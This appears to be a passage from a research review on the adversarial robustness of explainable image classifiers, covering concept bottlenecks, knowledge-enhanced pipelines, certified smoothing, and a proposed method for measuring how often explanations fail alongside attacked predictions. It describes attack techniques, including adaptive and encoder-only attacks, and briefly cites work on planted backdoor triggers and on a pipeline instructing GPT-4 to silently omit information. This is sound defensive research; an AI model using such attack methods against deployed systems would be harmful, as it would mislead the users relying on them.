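Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove a result about which module governs robustness. A neural probabilistic circuit (NPC) is a kind of concept bottleneck model. An attribute model estimates the probability of each value of each attribute, such as red or blue for colour. A probabilistic circuit, which is a network of sums and products that represents the joint distribution of attributes and classes, supplies the probability of each class given the attributes. The prediction for class y adds up all combinations of attribute values:

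$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{a_1,\dots,a_K}P(y\mid a_1,\dots,a_K)\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(a_k\mid x)$$

The theorem assumes that the attributes are independent of one another given the image. It measures change by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. Averaged over images, the largest change that a perturbation within the budget can cause in the class distribution is at most the largest change it can cause in the joint distribution of the attributes. That change is at most the sum of the largest changes in the distributions of the individual attributes.

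The reason is that the attack leaves the circuit's conditional probabilities unchanged, and for each combination of attributes the class probabilities add up to 1. Suppose (with invented numbers) that colour is the only attribute, and the circuit makes a no-entry sign 95 percent probable if the sign is red and 5 percent if it is blue. An attack lowers the probability of red from 0.9 to 0.6. The probability of a no-entry sign then falls from 0.86 to 0.59, a shift of 0.27, which is less than the 0.3 shift in the probability of red. A linear layer on raw concept scores has no such limit, as the example with 112 bird attributes showed.

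Chen and Zhao conclude that an NPC's robustness depends only on its attribute model. Their theorem supports a weaker claim, because it caps how far probabilities can move and does not directly limit the loss of accuracy. In the same example, if the probability of red falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the no-entry probability falls by only 0.09, from 0.545 to 0.455, but with two classes this changes the label. Two systems with the same cap can also differ greatly in practice.

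Their own experiments show this. They introduce a variant, RNPC, that uses the same trained attribute model and circuit as an NPC but combines them differently. A typical no-entry sign is red and round, with a slash. If an attack shifts the predicted colour to blue, an NPC uses the probability that a blue, round sign with a slash is a no-entry sign, which may be close to zero. RNPC counts attribute combinations that nearly match a class's typical ones toward that class. If the typical combinations of any two classes differ in at least d attributes, RNPC tolerates up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong attributes, much as an error-correcting code tolerates wrong digits.

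One of the datasets, MNIST-Add5, shows five handwritten digits side by side. The digits are the attributes, and the class is their sum. An attack with a budget of 0.11 (about 28/255) on a single digit reduces the accuracy on that digit to nearly 0 percent. Class accuracy is about 99 percent for both models on clean images. Under the attack, it falls below 40 percent for the NPC but stays above 80 percent for RNPC, so RNPC usually predicts the class correctly even though one component almost always fails. But the predicted digits are the explanation, and because one of them is nearly always wrong, the class and the full explanation are almost never both correct.

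The result probably doesn't carry over to most real datasets. Chen and Zhao restricted the digit combinations so that any two classes differ in all five places. On the full German traffic sign dataset (GTSRB), some classes differ in only one attribute, so RNPC can't tolerate any errors. They also aimed their attacks at the attributes. An attack that aims to change the class and is computed through the whole model might do more damage.

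On a subset of the traffic signs chosen so that RNPC could tolerate one wrong attribute, RNPC's advantage over ordinary bottlenecks shrank as the attack budget grew. Attacking any single attribute also sharply reduced accuracy on others. All the diamond-shaped signs in the subset are white, and Chen and Zhao suspect that the attribute model uses one property to recognise the other. Adversarial training of the attribute model reduced the loss of accuracy on other attributes.

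Chen and Zhao prove a smaller cap for RNPC than for the NPC if they also assume that the attribute model satisfies differential privacy (a limit on how much its output probabilities can depend on small changes in the input). With five attributes and the privacy level in their experiments, even the smaller cap is about 11. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so this cap rules nothing out, and the evidence for RNPC is the measured accuracies.

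One test also shows that stability alone is of little use. Setting the tolerance to all five digits made RNPC's output independent of the image, so accuracy was 29.9 percent with or without the attack.

### Pipelines with extra sensors

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) keeps a vulnerable classifier and adds models that fail in different ways. The combined system, KEMLP, recognises 12 types of German traffic sign. The added models detect shapes, colours and symbols, and rules connect their outputs to the class. A *permissive* rule has the form "if it is octagonal, it is a stop sign", and a *preventive* rule has the form "if it is a stop sign, it is octagonal". Each rule has a learned weight, and the system outputs the class with the highest resulting probability. The experiments score only the predicted class,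 although "octagonal" would also serve as an explanation for "stop sign".

Gürel and colleagues prove that such a system can be accurate even if its main classifier is wrong on every attacked image. In the simplest case there are n models of each kind. Each votes for its conclusion with probability α when the conclusion is true and with probability β when it is false. The printed bound on accuracy is 1 − exp(−2n(α − β)²), but the proof counts n independent votes where there are 2n. The standard inequality gives

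$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-\exp\left(-n(\alpha-\beta)^2\right)$$

which also approaches 1 as n grows. With α = 0.8, β = 0.3 and ten models of each kind, accuracy is at least 92 percent.

The result depends on two strong assumptions: the models err independently of one another given the class, and α and β are the same under attack as on clean images. An attacker who targets all the sensors at once could violate both.

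KEMLP is designed to make the assumptions plausible. GrabCut, an older segmentation algorithm that uses no neural network, separates the sign from its background, and a small network then classifies the shape from the border pixels alone. For digits and arrows, an edge filter first extracts the outline. These steps mostly still worked under perturbations that fooled the main classifier.

Gürel and colleagues ran two kinds of attack. The classifier-only attack used PGD on the main classifier. The other was meant to target the whole pipeline. Because parts of KEMLP have no usable gradient, the researchers trained a substitute network to imitate its outputs, attacked the substitute and transferred the perturbations to KEMLP. The table gives accuracy in percent.

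| Budget | Main classifier, attacked directly | KEMLP, same images | Main classifier, substitute attack | KEMLP, substitute attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.38 | 98.28 | 99.38 | 98.28 |
| 4/255 | 67.31 | 85.39 | 81.17 | 89.76 |
| 8/255 | 43.13 | 71.76 | 60.52 | 76.18 |
| 16/255 | 13.50 | 48.89 | 37.60 | 56.07 |
| 32/255 | 3.63 | 26.13 | 24.28 | 37.50 |

The left half is good evidence that extra sensors can limit the damage from a classifier-only attack. The right half is weaker evidence about direct attacks. An effective attack on the whole pipeline should do at least as much harm as a classifier-only attack, but the substitute attack did less. This comparison is rough because Gürel and colleagues tried 11 training mixes and report the best for each experiment, so the rule weights differ between the two runs. KEMLP's true robust accuracy could well be much lower than these figures.

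Extra sensors can also slightly lower accuracy. Under the substitute attack at 32/255, a main classifier adversarially trained at 16/255 scored 70.09 percent alone and 68.44 percent as part of KEMLP.

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues certified a pipeline for recognising primates that uses the hierarchy of primate categories as its knowledge. More than 50 percent of its predictions remained certified when an attacker perturbed half of the sensors. This scenario favours the pipeline, because changing the image normally changes the input to every sensor.

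Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, certify the whole pipeline against changes to the image, and so cover direct attacks too. They use *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation σ and takes the most frequent class. If that class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no perturbation smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

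can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a perturbation is its *ℓ2 norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

On AwA2, a set of animal photographs with annotated attributes, the share of images certified as correct at radius 2.0 rose from 36.0 percent for the best earlier method to 61.8 percent. On images of words, where the rules describe which letters can appear where, it rose from 24.8 to 73.6 percent at radius 0.5. On traffic signs, it rose only from 83.3 to 84.4 percent at radius 0.4. Zhang and colleagues report that adding models without the rules brings only a marginal improvement. These radii are modest, since changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6, well above the largest radius.

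*COLEP* (2024) extends the approach to systems that output a set of possible classes, with probabilistic circuits as the reasoning component.

Rules can only catch outputs that contradict them. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) examines a different threat, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger during training. Across four reasoning tasks, the symbolic layer could reject target outputs that broke its rules, but attacks could still succeed when the target was compatible with the rules, and the encoder still learned the trigger. The same limit should apply to defending against perturbations. A rule that herring gulls have white bellies would flag a "herring gull" with a red belly, but it would accept the attacked painted bunting in Gulshad and colleagues' example, because its label and attributes had changed together.

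## When has an explanation failed?

When the classifier labels the attacked image of a painted bunting "herring gull" and the explainer cites a "white belly", the explanation is wrong about the bird. It may still be right about the classifier, if the perturbation pushed the features toward whatever the network links with white bellies and this changed the decision. An explanation that cited the red belly would be true of the bird but would give no reason to answer "herring gull".

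### Correct about the image, faithful to the classifier

An explanation is *correct about the image* if what it says about the image is true, and *faithful to the classifier* if it reports what caused the classifier's decision. When a classifier gets an unaltered image right for sensible reasons, the same explanation can be both. A successful attack makes this much harder because the decision then rests on features that misrepresent the image. The explanation will usually either say something false about the image or leave out the cause of the decision.

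There are exceptions, because a real detail can cause a wrong decision. Yamauchi and colleagues found a likely example when they ran FaithTrace on misclassified photographs that had not been attacked. A classifier had mislabeled a jay as a little blue heron, and FaithTrace's top phrase was "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the background probably caused the mistake. For a developer, this explanation is a success even though the label is wrong.

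Whether an explanation has failed also depends on its phrasing. "The bird has a white belly" is a claim about the bird, while "the model detected a white belly" is a claim about the model and may be true of the attacked bunting. Wojciechowski and colleagues generate texts of the second kind, but a user could easily read "it detected water in the lower half" as saying that there is water there. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which claim they are scoring.

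Evaluators also need to score inheritance separately for correctness and faithfulness. Suppose that 100 classifier-only attacks succeed, and that 70 of the resulting explanations describe the wrong species while 30 still describe the right one. The explainer failed on correctness 70 times. Those 70 explanations may all be faithful, though, and the other 30 are suspect because they support an answer that the classifier didn't give. An image captioner that takes no input from the classifier could be correct all 100 times without explaining any of the classifier's decisions.

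Under one published test of faithfulness, joint failure counts in the explainer's favour. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) describes how Wiegreffe and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to the inputs of language models that output both a label and an explanation. If the explanation depends on the same process as the label, both should become unstable at about the same noise level. Wiegreffe and colleagues treat this as a necessary condition for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient, because two outputs that share an encoder could fail at the same noise level for unrelated reasons.

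A third property, *plausibility*, is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and it is easily confused with the other two. "White belly" is a plausible reason for classifying a bird as a herring gull, even if the bird's belly is not white or the classifier did not use belly colour. Training can favour plausibility over faithfulness. Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) argue in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* that explainers trained on human-written sentences learn to produce what the annotators wanted to read, which need not match the classifier's reasoning.

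### Four outcomes

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) starts from an image that the model classifies correctly and explains well. An attack on that image can change the predicted class, the explanation, both or neither.

| Prediction | Explanation | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | the right class and a good reason |
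| unchanged | changed | the right class and a wrong or secondary reason |
| changed | unchanged | the wrong class and a reason for the right one |
| changed | changed | the wrong class and a reason that supports it, or one that fits neither class |

When only the explanation changes, a user who checks only the class will not notice. The harm comes later, if the user acts on the explanation. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a bank that correctly rejects a loan application but gives the wrong reason, so the applicant fixes the wrong problem. Similarly, a medical system that gives the right diagnosis but the wrong reason for it could lead to the wrong treatment.

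When an attack changes the predicted class but not the explanation, the contradiction between them can warn the reader. For example, anyone who knows what gulls look like should doubt "Herring gull, because it has a red belly and a blue head." There is no contradiction to notice if the explanation is vague enough to suit both classes, and some explainers may remove the contradiction. Wojciechowski and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to leave out any detected pattern that doesn't fit the class name, and never to mention the omission. If an attack changes the label but leaves some of the true patterns on the list, GPT-4 would probably drop the ones that contradict the new label.

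If the prediction and the explanation change together, as with the bunting, the explanation gives the user another reason to believe the wrong class. Vadillo and colleagues regard this as the most direct extension of ordinary adversarial examples to explainable models. A user is more likely to notice an attack if the explanation fits neither the true class nor the predicted one.

How hard it is to deceive a user depends on the user's expertise and the setting. Vadillo and colleagues argue that a user with no expertise will accept any combination of class and explanation, that a user with some expertise expects the explanation to match either the class or the visible features, and that only ambiguity can deceive an expert. In an autonomous car, nobody has time to read the explanation, so only the class matters. They reason about what users would do but don't test these claims on people.

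Existing user studies concern ordinary errors and suggest that people miss many of them. In *PCNN* (2023), participants saw a photograph of a bird, a classifier's answer and pictures of similar birds, and had to accept or reject the answer. When all the pictures came from the predicted species, they accepted up to 85 percent of the answers. Showing pictures from several probable species raised their accuracy from 54.55 to 64.58 percent. Even then, they accepted 79.78 percent of the correct answers but rejected only 49.31 percent of the wrong ones, about the same as guessing.

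Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested wrong explanations more directly. They had 136 people identify birds, first alone and then with a model's advice and explanation. Some explanations were wrong even though the advice was right. The correctness of the explanations and the participants' expertise both affected how participants relied on the advice. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, also with 136 participants, add that people's preference for verbal or visual information affects reliance too. They call an explanation technique imperfect if its explanations may not align with the predicted class. The attacked bunting's "white belly" would not count as an imperfect explanation under that definition, because it aligns with the predicted class, "herring gull".

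### Word overlap

To sort results into the four outcomes, a researcher needs a rule for when an explanation has changed. The simplest rule is to count the words it shares with the original. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word, but neither measures whether an explanation is true.

Word overlap can rate a false description as a better match than a true one. If the correct description is "this bird has a red belly and a blue head", the false version "this bird has a white belly and a white head" keeps eight of the ten words and five of the nine adjacent word pairs. The true version "The head is blue and the underparts are red" shares only four of its nine words with the original, and none of its word pairs.

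The scores also mean little without a baseline, as the noise test by Wojciechowski and colleagues shows. They used 500 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of ten classes such as library, volcano and coral reef. They added random Gaussian noise to every pixel value and compared the explanations before and after.

| Texts compared | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Same image, with and without 5 percent noise | 41.33 | not given |
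| Same image, with and without 20 percent noise | 30.87 | 0.521 |
| Images from different classes | 26.01 | 0.469 |

Explanations of different classes already have a BLEU score of 26.01, probably in part because they all follow the same pattern ("The model classified this image as..."). The score of 30.87 under the stronger noise should therefore be compared with 26.01 rather than with 0. On a scale where 26.01 counts as 0 percent and the score for identical texts, 100, counts as 100 percent, the similarity is about 21 percent at the lower noise level and 7 percent at the higher one.

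Random noise alone lowers this pipeline's BLEU score to about 40, so a score of 40 after an attack would not by itself show that the attack was effective. The attack's effect is the damage beyond what noise of the same size causes. The published noise levels are too large for comparison with a typical attack, since "5 percent" noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times a budget of 4/255.

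A second baseline, a rerun on the unaltered image, is missing. Without it, neither noise comparison can separate the effect of the noise from GPT-4's own variation in wording. Comparing the lists of neurons instead of the finished paragraphs would avoid this problem, as well as errors introduced in writing the paragraphs. Annotators who checked the paragraphs against the lists found that 8 percent contained information that was not on the list and 44 percent left out something important.

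The test doesn't show whether the change was a failure, either. The stronger noise changed most of the predicted classes, and a faithful explanation should change with the class. The classifier, a ResNet-18, is right on only 41.4 percent of ImageNet's validation images, so some of the original explanations were probably for wrong predictions. Distinguishing inheritance from general instability would require separate results for images whose predicted class changed and images whose predicted class didn't.

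### Sentence embeddings and the class a reader would infer

Sentence-embedding similarity deals with the paraphrase problem. A language model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Paraphrases usually have similar vectors, but so do sentences on the same topic. The score may therefore barely change when a bird's "red belly" becomes a "white belly", even though the color is the one word that matters.

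A variant uses CLIP to compare the explanation with the image. Yamauchi and colleagues object that this rewards a text for describing what is visible, whether or not it influenced the classifier. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, two earlier methods based on CLIP similarity picked "feeding on ground" and "birdseed". The seeds are visible, but they don't distinguish a brambling from many other birds. FaithTrace picked "orange mottled plumage". CLIP's own features also collapse easily under attack, so a researcher should compare the text with the clean image, because the attacked one might fool CLIP as well.

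Another approach is to ask which class a reader would infer from the explanation alone. The explanation has changed with the label if the text for the attacked bunting leads readers to infer "herring gull" rather than "painted bunting". This approach handles paraphrase well and gives proper weight to the words that distinguish the classes. A related measure, *simulatability*, is how much better people predict a model's output when they see its explanation. Ambsdorf describes an automated version that replaces the people with a second model.

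However, the reader has to be able to identify the class from a good explanation. The sentence classifier that Hendricks and colleagues trained misclassified most human-written sentences, so a wrong guess from it often wouldn't mean that the explanation had failed. Researchers must also delete the class name from the text, or the reader will repeat it. The measure shows only which class the explanation fits, and a text can point to the right species while still containing false statements.

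### Checking attributes against the image

The direct way to test whether an explanation is correct is to break it into separate statements and check each against the photograph. For birds, much of this checking can be automated, because the CUB photographs come with annotated attributes. The clean image's annotations still apply after the attack, because the perturbation is too small to change what a person sees.

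The share of true statements isn't enough to tell whether an explanation has failed, since "this bird has wings" is always true. It helps to also count how many of the original true statements remain. Suppose a bird has a red belly, a blue head and a green back, and the explanation mentions all three. After the attack, it mentions a white belly and a blue head. Half of the new statements are true, but only one of the three original ones remains.

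Majority-vote annotations, like those that Koh and colleagues use, can also be wrong for an unusual specimen. If an object detector is used as the checker and is run on the attacked image, the perturbation may transfer to it. Some statements can't be checked against the image at all. Yamauchi and colleagues report that earlier methods explained a photograph of a bee-eater with phrases such as "distinctive chirping sound".

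### Masking regions and neurons

To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to change the classifier or its input. If the explanation identifies the real cause, removing that cause should change the prediction. Wojciechowski and colleagues had annotators read an explanation and cover the parts of the image it mentioned with white rectangles, up to half of the total area. In a second test, the annotators covered everything except those parts. In a third, they used the explanation to pick up to five neurons that seemed most influential, and the researchers switched these off. The table gives the percentage of images whose predicted class changed.

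| Explanations from | Named regions covered | Everything else covered | Chosen neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron-description pipeline | 88 | 66 | 66 |
| NLX-GPT | 60 | 84 | 19 |
| An image captioner | 50 | 80 | 20 |

A faithful explanation should score high in the first and third columns and low in the second, so the pipeline does best on all three. But covering the regions mentioned by the captioner, which has no connection to the classifier, still changes half of the predictions. Covering the main object will do that whatever the classifier's reasons were, so 50 percent is closer to a baseline than to evidence of faithfulness. The neuron test may also favour the pipeline, because the annotators chose from a list of phrases like those that make up the pipeline's texts.

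Yamauchi and colleagues point out that masking can't separate two concepts in the same place. For example, the masks for "snake body" and "scaly texture" would be almost the same rectangle. Relations between features are hard to mask at all. On an attacked image, a white rectangle would also remove part of the perturbation, so the label might change back for a reason unrelated to what the explanation named.

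### Influence scores

The alternative that Yamauchi and colleagues proposed in 2026 leaves the image alone and works on the features. Let z be the features, g_c the score of the predicted class c, and h a learned map from the classifier's features into CLIP's feature space. For a phrase t, the direction v_t is the one in which z must move for h(z) to become more similar to CLIP's vector for t as fast as possible. The *directional score* is the rate at which the class score rises along that direction:

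$$\nabla_z g_c(z)\cdot\frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert},\qquad v_t=\nabla_z\,\mathrm{sim}(h(z),t)$$

As an invented example, suppose there are two features and the gradient of the "herring gull" score is (3, 1). If the direction for "white belly" is (0.6, 0.8), its score is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so "white belly" supports the decision. If the direction for "red belly" is (−0.8, 0.6), its score is −1.8, so "red belly" counts against it. A derivative describes only very small changes, so Yamauchi and colleagues also move the features by 1 to 32 percent of their length and record how the classifier's confidence changes.

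On 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, the top phrase from FaithTrace had a negative directional score in 3.6 percent of cases, compared with 25.4 percent for TEXTER. This difference is weaker evidence for FaithTrace than it appears, because FaithTrace chooses its phrases by the same score used to evaluate them. Phrases drawn at random from the bank had negative scores in 85.5 percent of cases, which is odd because language models wrote them to suit the predicted class. Perhaps most of them don't matter to the classifier, or perhaps the map into CLIP's space often misplaces them, in which case the score isn't a reliable measure of faithfulness.

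Measures of faithfulness can disagree. In a thesis, Ambsdorf compared the inputs that most influenced a model's answer with those that most influenced its explanation. Ambsdorf expected the two to match more closely when the explainer depended more on the features behind the answer. They did for text inputs on one dataset, but not for images on that dataset or for either type of input on a second dataset. Two other measures in the thesis didn't necessarily correlate with this one.

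### Human ratings

Researchers usually judge explanations by asking people to rate them, and these ratings mostly capture plausibility. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked five researchers in explainable AI and five laypeople to rate explanations from 1 to 5. Their pipeline's explanations averaged 3.07 for how convincing they were, compared with 2.25 for NLX-GPT's and 2.08 for the captioner's. Agreement between raters was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect). The raters also judged how well they understood the decision after reading the text, but this records an impression and doesn't measure faithfulness.

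Studying attacks would also require changes to common rating procedures. In e-ViL, a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, raters see the image and the question and judge whether the explanation justifies the answer. The human-written reference explanations average only 79.3 out of 100, so an explainer's score should be compared with 79.3 rather than 100. The benchmark also collects ratings only for questions that the model answered correctly, which would exclude every successful attack.

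## How can the inheritance be measured?

Given a test for whether an explanation has failed, a researcher can measure inheritance by fooling the classifier, counting the explanations that fail along with it, and correcting for the failures that random noise of the same size would also cause. A second attack, aimed at the explanations, shows whether the remaining ones are hard to break or survived only because the first attack did not target them.

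The procedure below combines practices from research on adversarial attacks and transfer learning, but it isn't an established standard. The numbers in its worked examples are invented.

### The procedure

1. Fix the perturbation budget, the attacker's knowledge of the system and the test for a failed explanation.
2. Keep only the images on which the class and the explanation are both right without an attack.
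3. Run a classifier-only attack on these images, and set aside the ones whose class changes.
4. Give the explainer the set-aside images again, with random noise of equal size in place of the attack.
5. Run a direct attack on the explanations, with the same budget.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at several budgets.

Step 1 follows *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples. The guide asks evaluators to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities precisely, because a claim of robustness is often impossible to refute without that statement. For explanations, the statement should also specify the failure test, because a researcher who chose between word overlap and attribute checks after seeing the results could report very different failure rates.

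Papers differ on step 2. Carlini and colleagues note that many require the classifier to be right about the original image, while others count any change of class. Measuring inheritance requires both the class and the explanation to be correct for the original image, because an attack can't make an explanation false if it already was.

Gulshad and colleagues' bunting is an example of step 3. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a related attack that targets only the vision encoder of a vision-language model, without computing gradients through the rest of the model. An attack on the encoder may change features in directions the classifier's head ignores. Because it can therefore damage explanations without changing the predicted class, its results aren't interchangeable with those of a classifier-only attack.

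If the noise in step 4 is drawn uniformly from −ε to ε, it is weaker than the PGD attack, which tends to change many pixels by the full ε. Such noise has a root-mean-square size of ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. A fairer substitute keeps the size of each change the attack made and picks its sign at random.

One draw of noise per image, or an average over several, is enough. Counting an explanation as failed if any of many draws broke it would inflate the baseline. If each draw had an independent 4 percent chance of breaking the explanation, at least one of 100 draws would break it 98 percent of the time. Carlini and colleagues suggest 10,000 or more draws per image, but that is to check whether random search finds adversarial examples that the other attacks missed.

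### The inheritance rate

Let p be the share of explanations that fail under the classifier-only attack, and q the share that fail under noise, both counted on the images whose class the attack changed. The *inheritance rate* is

$$I=\frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

The formula assumes that a share q of the explanations would fail under any disturbance of this size, and that the attack breaks a share I of the rest. Then p = q + (1 − q)I, and solving for I gives the formula. Toxicologists use the same correction, called Abbott's formula, to allow for insects that would have died without the insecticide. A rate of 0 means that the attack did no more damage than noise, and a rate of 1 means that every explanation failed.

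Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 bird photographs at ε = 4/255. The class and the explanation are both right for 680 of them, and the classifier-only attack changes the class of 646 of those.

| Condition | Failed explanations, out of 646 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-only attack | 420 | 65 percent |
| Random noise | 26 | 4 percent |
| Direct attack | 633 | 98 percent |

The inheritance rate is (0.65 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or about 64 percent. The correction makes little difference here because noise breaks few explanations.

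With n images, the 95 percent interval for p is roughly

$$p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=0.65\pm 0.037$$

or about ±4 points, and the interval for the inheritance rate is about as wide. With only 100 images, it would be about ±9 points for p. These intervals cover only the luck of which photographs were in the sample. They don't allow for a weak attack or a poor failure test, either of which could shift the result by much more.

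The correction is large for an unstable explainer. If p is 95 percent and q is 90 percent, the inheritance rate is only 50 percent, with a margin of error of about ±20 points even with 646 images. The explainer fails so often under noise that the experiment can hardly measure inheritance.

The totals also don't show which explanations failed. If all 26 that fail under noise are among the 420 that fail under the attack, the attack breaks 394 of the 620 noise-resistant explanations, or 64 percent, which matches the formula. If only 10 of the 26 are among the 420, the attack breaks 410 of the 620, or 66 percent. The formula gives the lowest share consistent with the totals. A researcher who records the results for each image can report the exact share.

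### Defect inheritance rate in transfer learning

Research on transfer learning already has a measure with a similar name. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReMoS* (a different group from the one behind *CARE*) study developers who download a public model, the *teacher*, and train it further on their own data to get a *student*. An attacker can study the teacher in full and compute perturbations on it, then try them on the student. The *defect inheritance rate* (DIR) is the student's error rate on these malicious inputs:

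$$\mathrm{DIR}=\operatorname{mean}_{(\tilde{x},y)\in D_M}\ \mathbb{I}\left[f(\tilde{x})\neq y\right]$$

where D_M is the set of malicious inputs, f is the student, and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the student's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right.

| | Inheritance rate | Defect inheritance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model that the attacker targets | the classifier | the teacher |
| What counts as a failure | a failed explanation | a wrong class from the student |
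| Inputs counted | images whose class the attack changed, with class and explanation both right beforehand | all malicious inputs |
| Correction for noise | yes | no |

In the example, a rate calculated like DIR would be the uncorrected 65 percent. Zhang and colleagues report average rates from 52.58 to 97.85 percent across seven kinds of defect in image and language models. The defects include ordinary adversarial examples and hidden triggers that an attacker plants in the teacher. The reported rates are all for classification, so they show that fragility can pass between models but don't give a rate for explanations.

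DIR has no noise correction, but Zhang and colleagues train a student from scratch, without the teacher's weights, and treat its DIR as the minimum. This student can still fail, because perturbations often transfer between unrelated models. The equivalent for explanations would be an explainer of the same design, built on a separately trained encoder and given no label from the attacked classifier. If it failed on 15 percent of the 646 images, the share of failures that depends on the link to the classifier would be about (0.65 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or 59 percent. Noise can't provide this correction, because it doesn't target anything two models might share.

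DIR also depends on which layer an attack targets. For students trained in the ordinary way, it averaged 75.50 percent for attacks on the teacher's penultimate layer and 51.92 percent for attacks guided by neurons throughout the network. Zhang and colleagues suspect that later layers correct some of the disturbance in the middle ones. An explainer that takes its features from just before the classifier's head, like those of Hendricks and colleagues and of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, would not benefit from that correction.

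DIR can also vary a lot with details of training. The method in *ReMoS* discards the teacher's weights that matter little for the student's task. In the original experiments, its average DIR on a ResNet-18 was 15 percent. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) measured 40 percent for the same method and kind of network. It attributes the difference to the original set-up's extra Dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training. Adding these layers alone lowered the DIR of ordinary students from 79 to 44 percent. Inheritance rates for two explainers are probably just as hard to compare unless the same researchers trained and attacked both in the same way.

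### What a direct attack adds

In the invented example, 226 explanations survive the classifier-only attack, but only 13 survive the direct attack. The direct attack therefore breaks at least 213 explanations that seemed robust. The explainer that depends on a + 2b in the two-feature example shows the same pattern.

An attacker who cares only about the class, or who doesn't know that an explainer exists, breaks 65 percent of the explanations. An attacker who wants a false explanation and targets the explainer directly breaks 98 percent. If the direct attack had broken only 70 percent, most of the explanations that survived the first attack would have looked hard to break. A result below 65 percent would have shown that the direct attack was weak, as the substitute attack on KEMLP was.

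The researcher should also run the direct attack on the 34 images whose class didn't change, because the robust accuracy of the explanations is calculated over all 680 images that were right to begin with. If the attack breaks the explanations for 30 of those 34, 17 of the 680 explanations remain, which is a robust accuracy of 2.5 percent.

In research on defences, a direct attack of this kind would count as *adaptive*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks very limited as evidence of robustness. A classifier-only attack is non-adaptive with respect to the explainer, so a low inheritance rate can't show that the explainer is robust, although it does answer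 the narrower question of whether the explanations fail when the class does.

Even adaptive attacks are easy to get wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested 13 published defences and broke all of them, substantially reducing their claimed accuracy. The developers of nearly all 13 had already run adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. They studied classifiers, but several of their recommendations also apply to explanations.

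The first way to measure the inheritance is to attack the whole system if gradients can pass through it or, if they can't, the few parts that matter. In Wojciechowski and colleagues' pipeline, an attacker has no gradients for GPT-4 but could attack the list of influential neurons.

Another option is to choose a loss that is *consistent*, meaning that a higher loss always corresponds to a stronger attack. If the original explanation is "this bird has a red belly" and the attack only lowers the probability of those words, even a perfectly optimised attack might change the explanation to "the underparts are red", which is still true. It would be better to raise the probability of a particular false sentence, such as "this bird has a white belly". For an attribute model, the attack can lower the score for "red belly" and raise the one for "white belly".

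A third option is to alter the original image until its features at some inner layer match those of a real photograph from another class. An explainer that takes only those features can't distinguish the two images. This attack needs no gradients from the explainer, so it works even if the explainer generates its sentences in a way that blocks gradients.

After running several attacks, the researcher should combine the results image by image, counting an explanation as failed if any attack breaks it, as AutoAttack does and as Athalye and colleagues advise. If five of the 420 explanations that failed under the classifier-only attack had survived the direct attack, the combined total would be 638 failures rather than the 633 from the direct attack alone.

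### Curves instead of a single budget

Comparing models at a single attack budget can be misleading, because a model that is more robust at small budgets may be less robust at large ones. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019) plots accuracy against attack size for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the first with a clean accuracy of 90.9 percent and the second with 68.4 percent. The second becomes more accurate once the root-mean-square change exceeds about 0.013, which equals 3.3/255 if every value changes by the same amount.

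Woods and colleagues summarise such a curve by the area between it and the accuracy of a naive classifier. If accuracy falls in a straight line, the area is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}S(A-N)$$

where A is clean accuracy, N is the naive accuracy (10 percent for ten classes), and S is the size of attack at which the classifier becomes no better than naive. For the first classifier, S is about 0.03, and the area is ½ × 0.03 × 0.809, or about 0.012. For the second, S is about 0.07, and the area is ½ × 0.07 × 0.584, or about 0.020. By this measure, the second classifier is better despite its low clean accuracy. A similar area could summarise explanations, with an explainer that ignores the image as the naive baseline. The area gives equal weight to every attack size, though, and a user who will only ever face tiny perturbations should prefer the first classifier.

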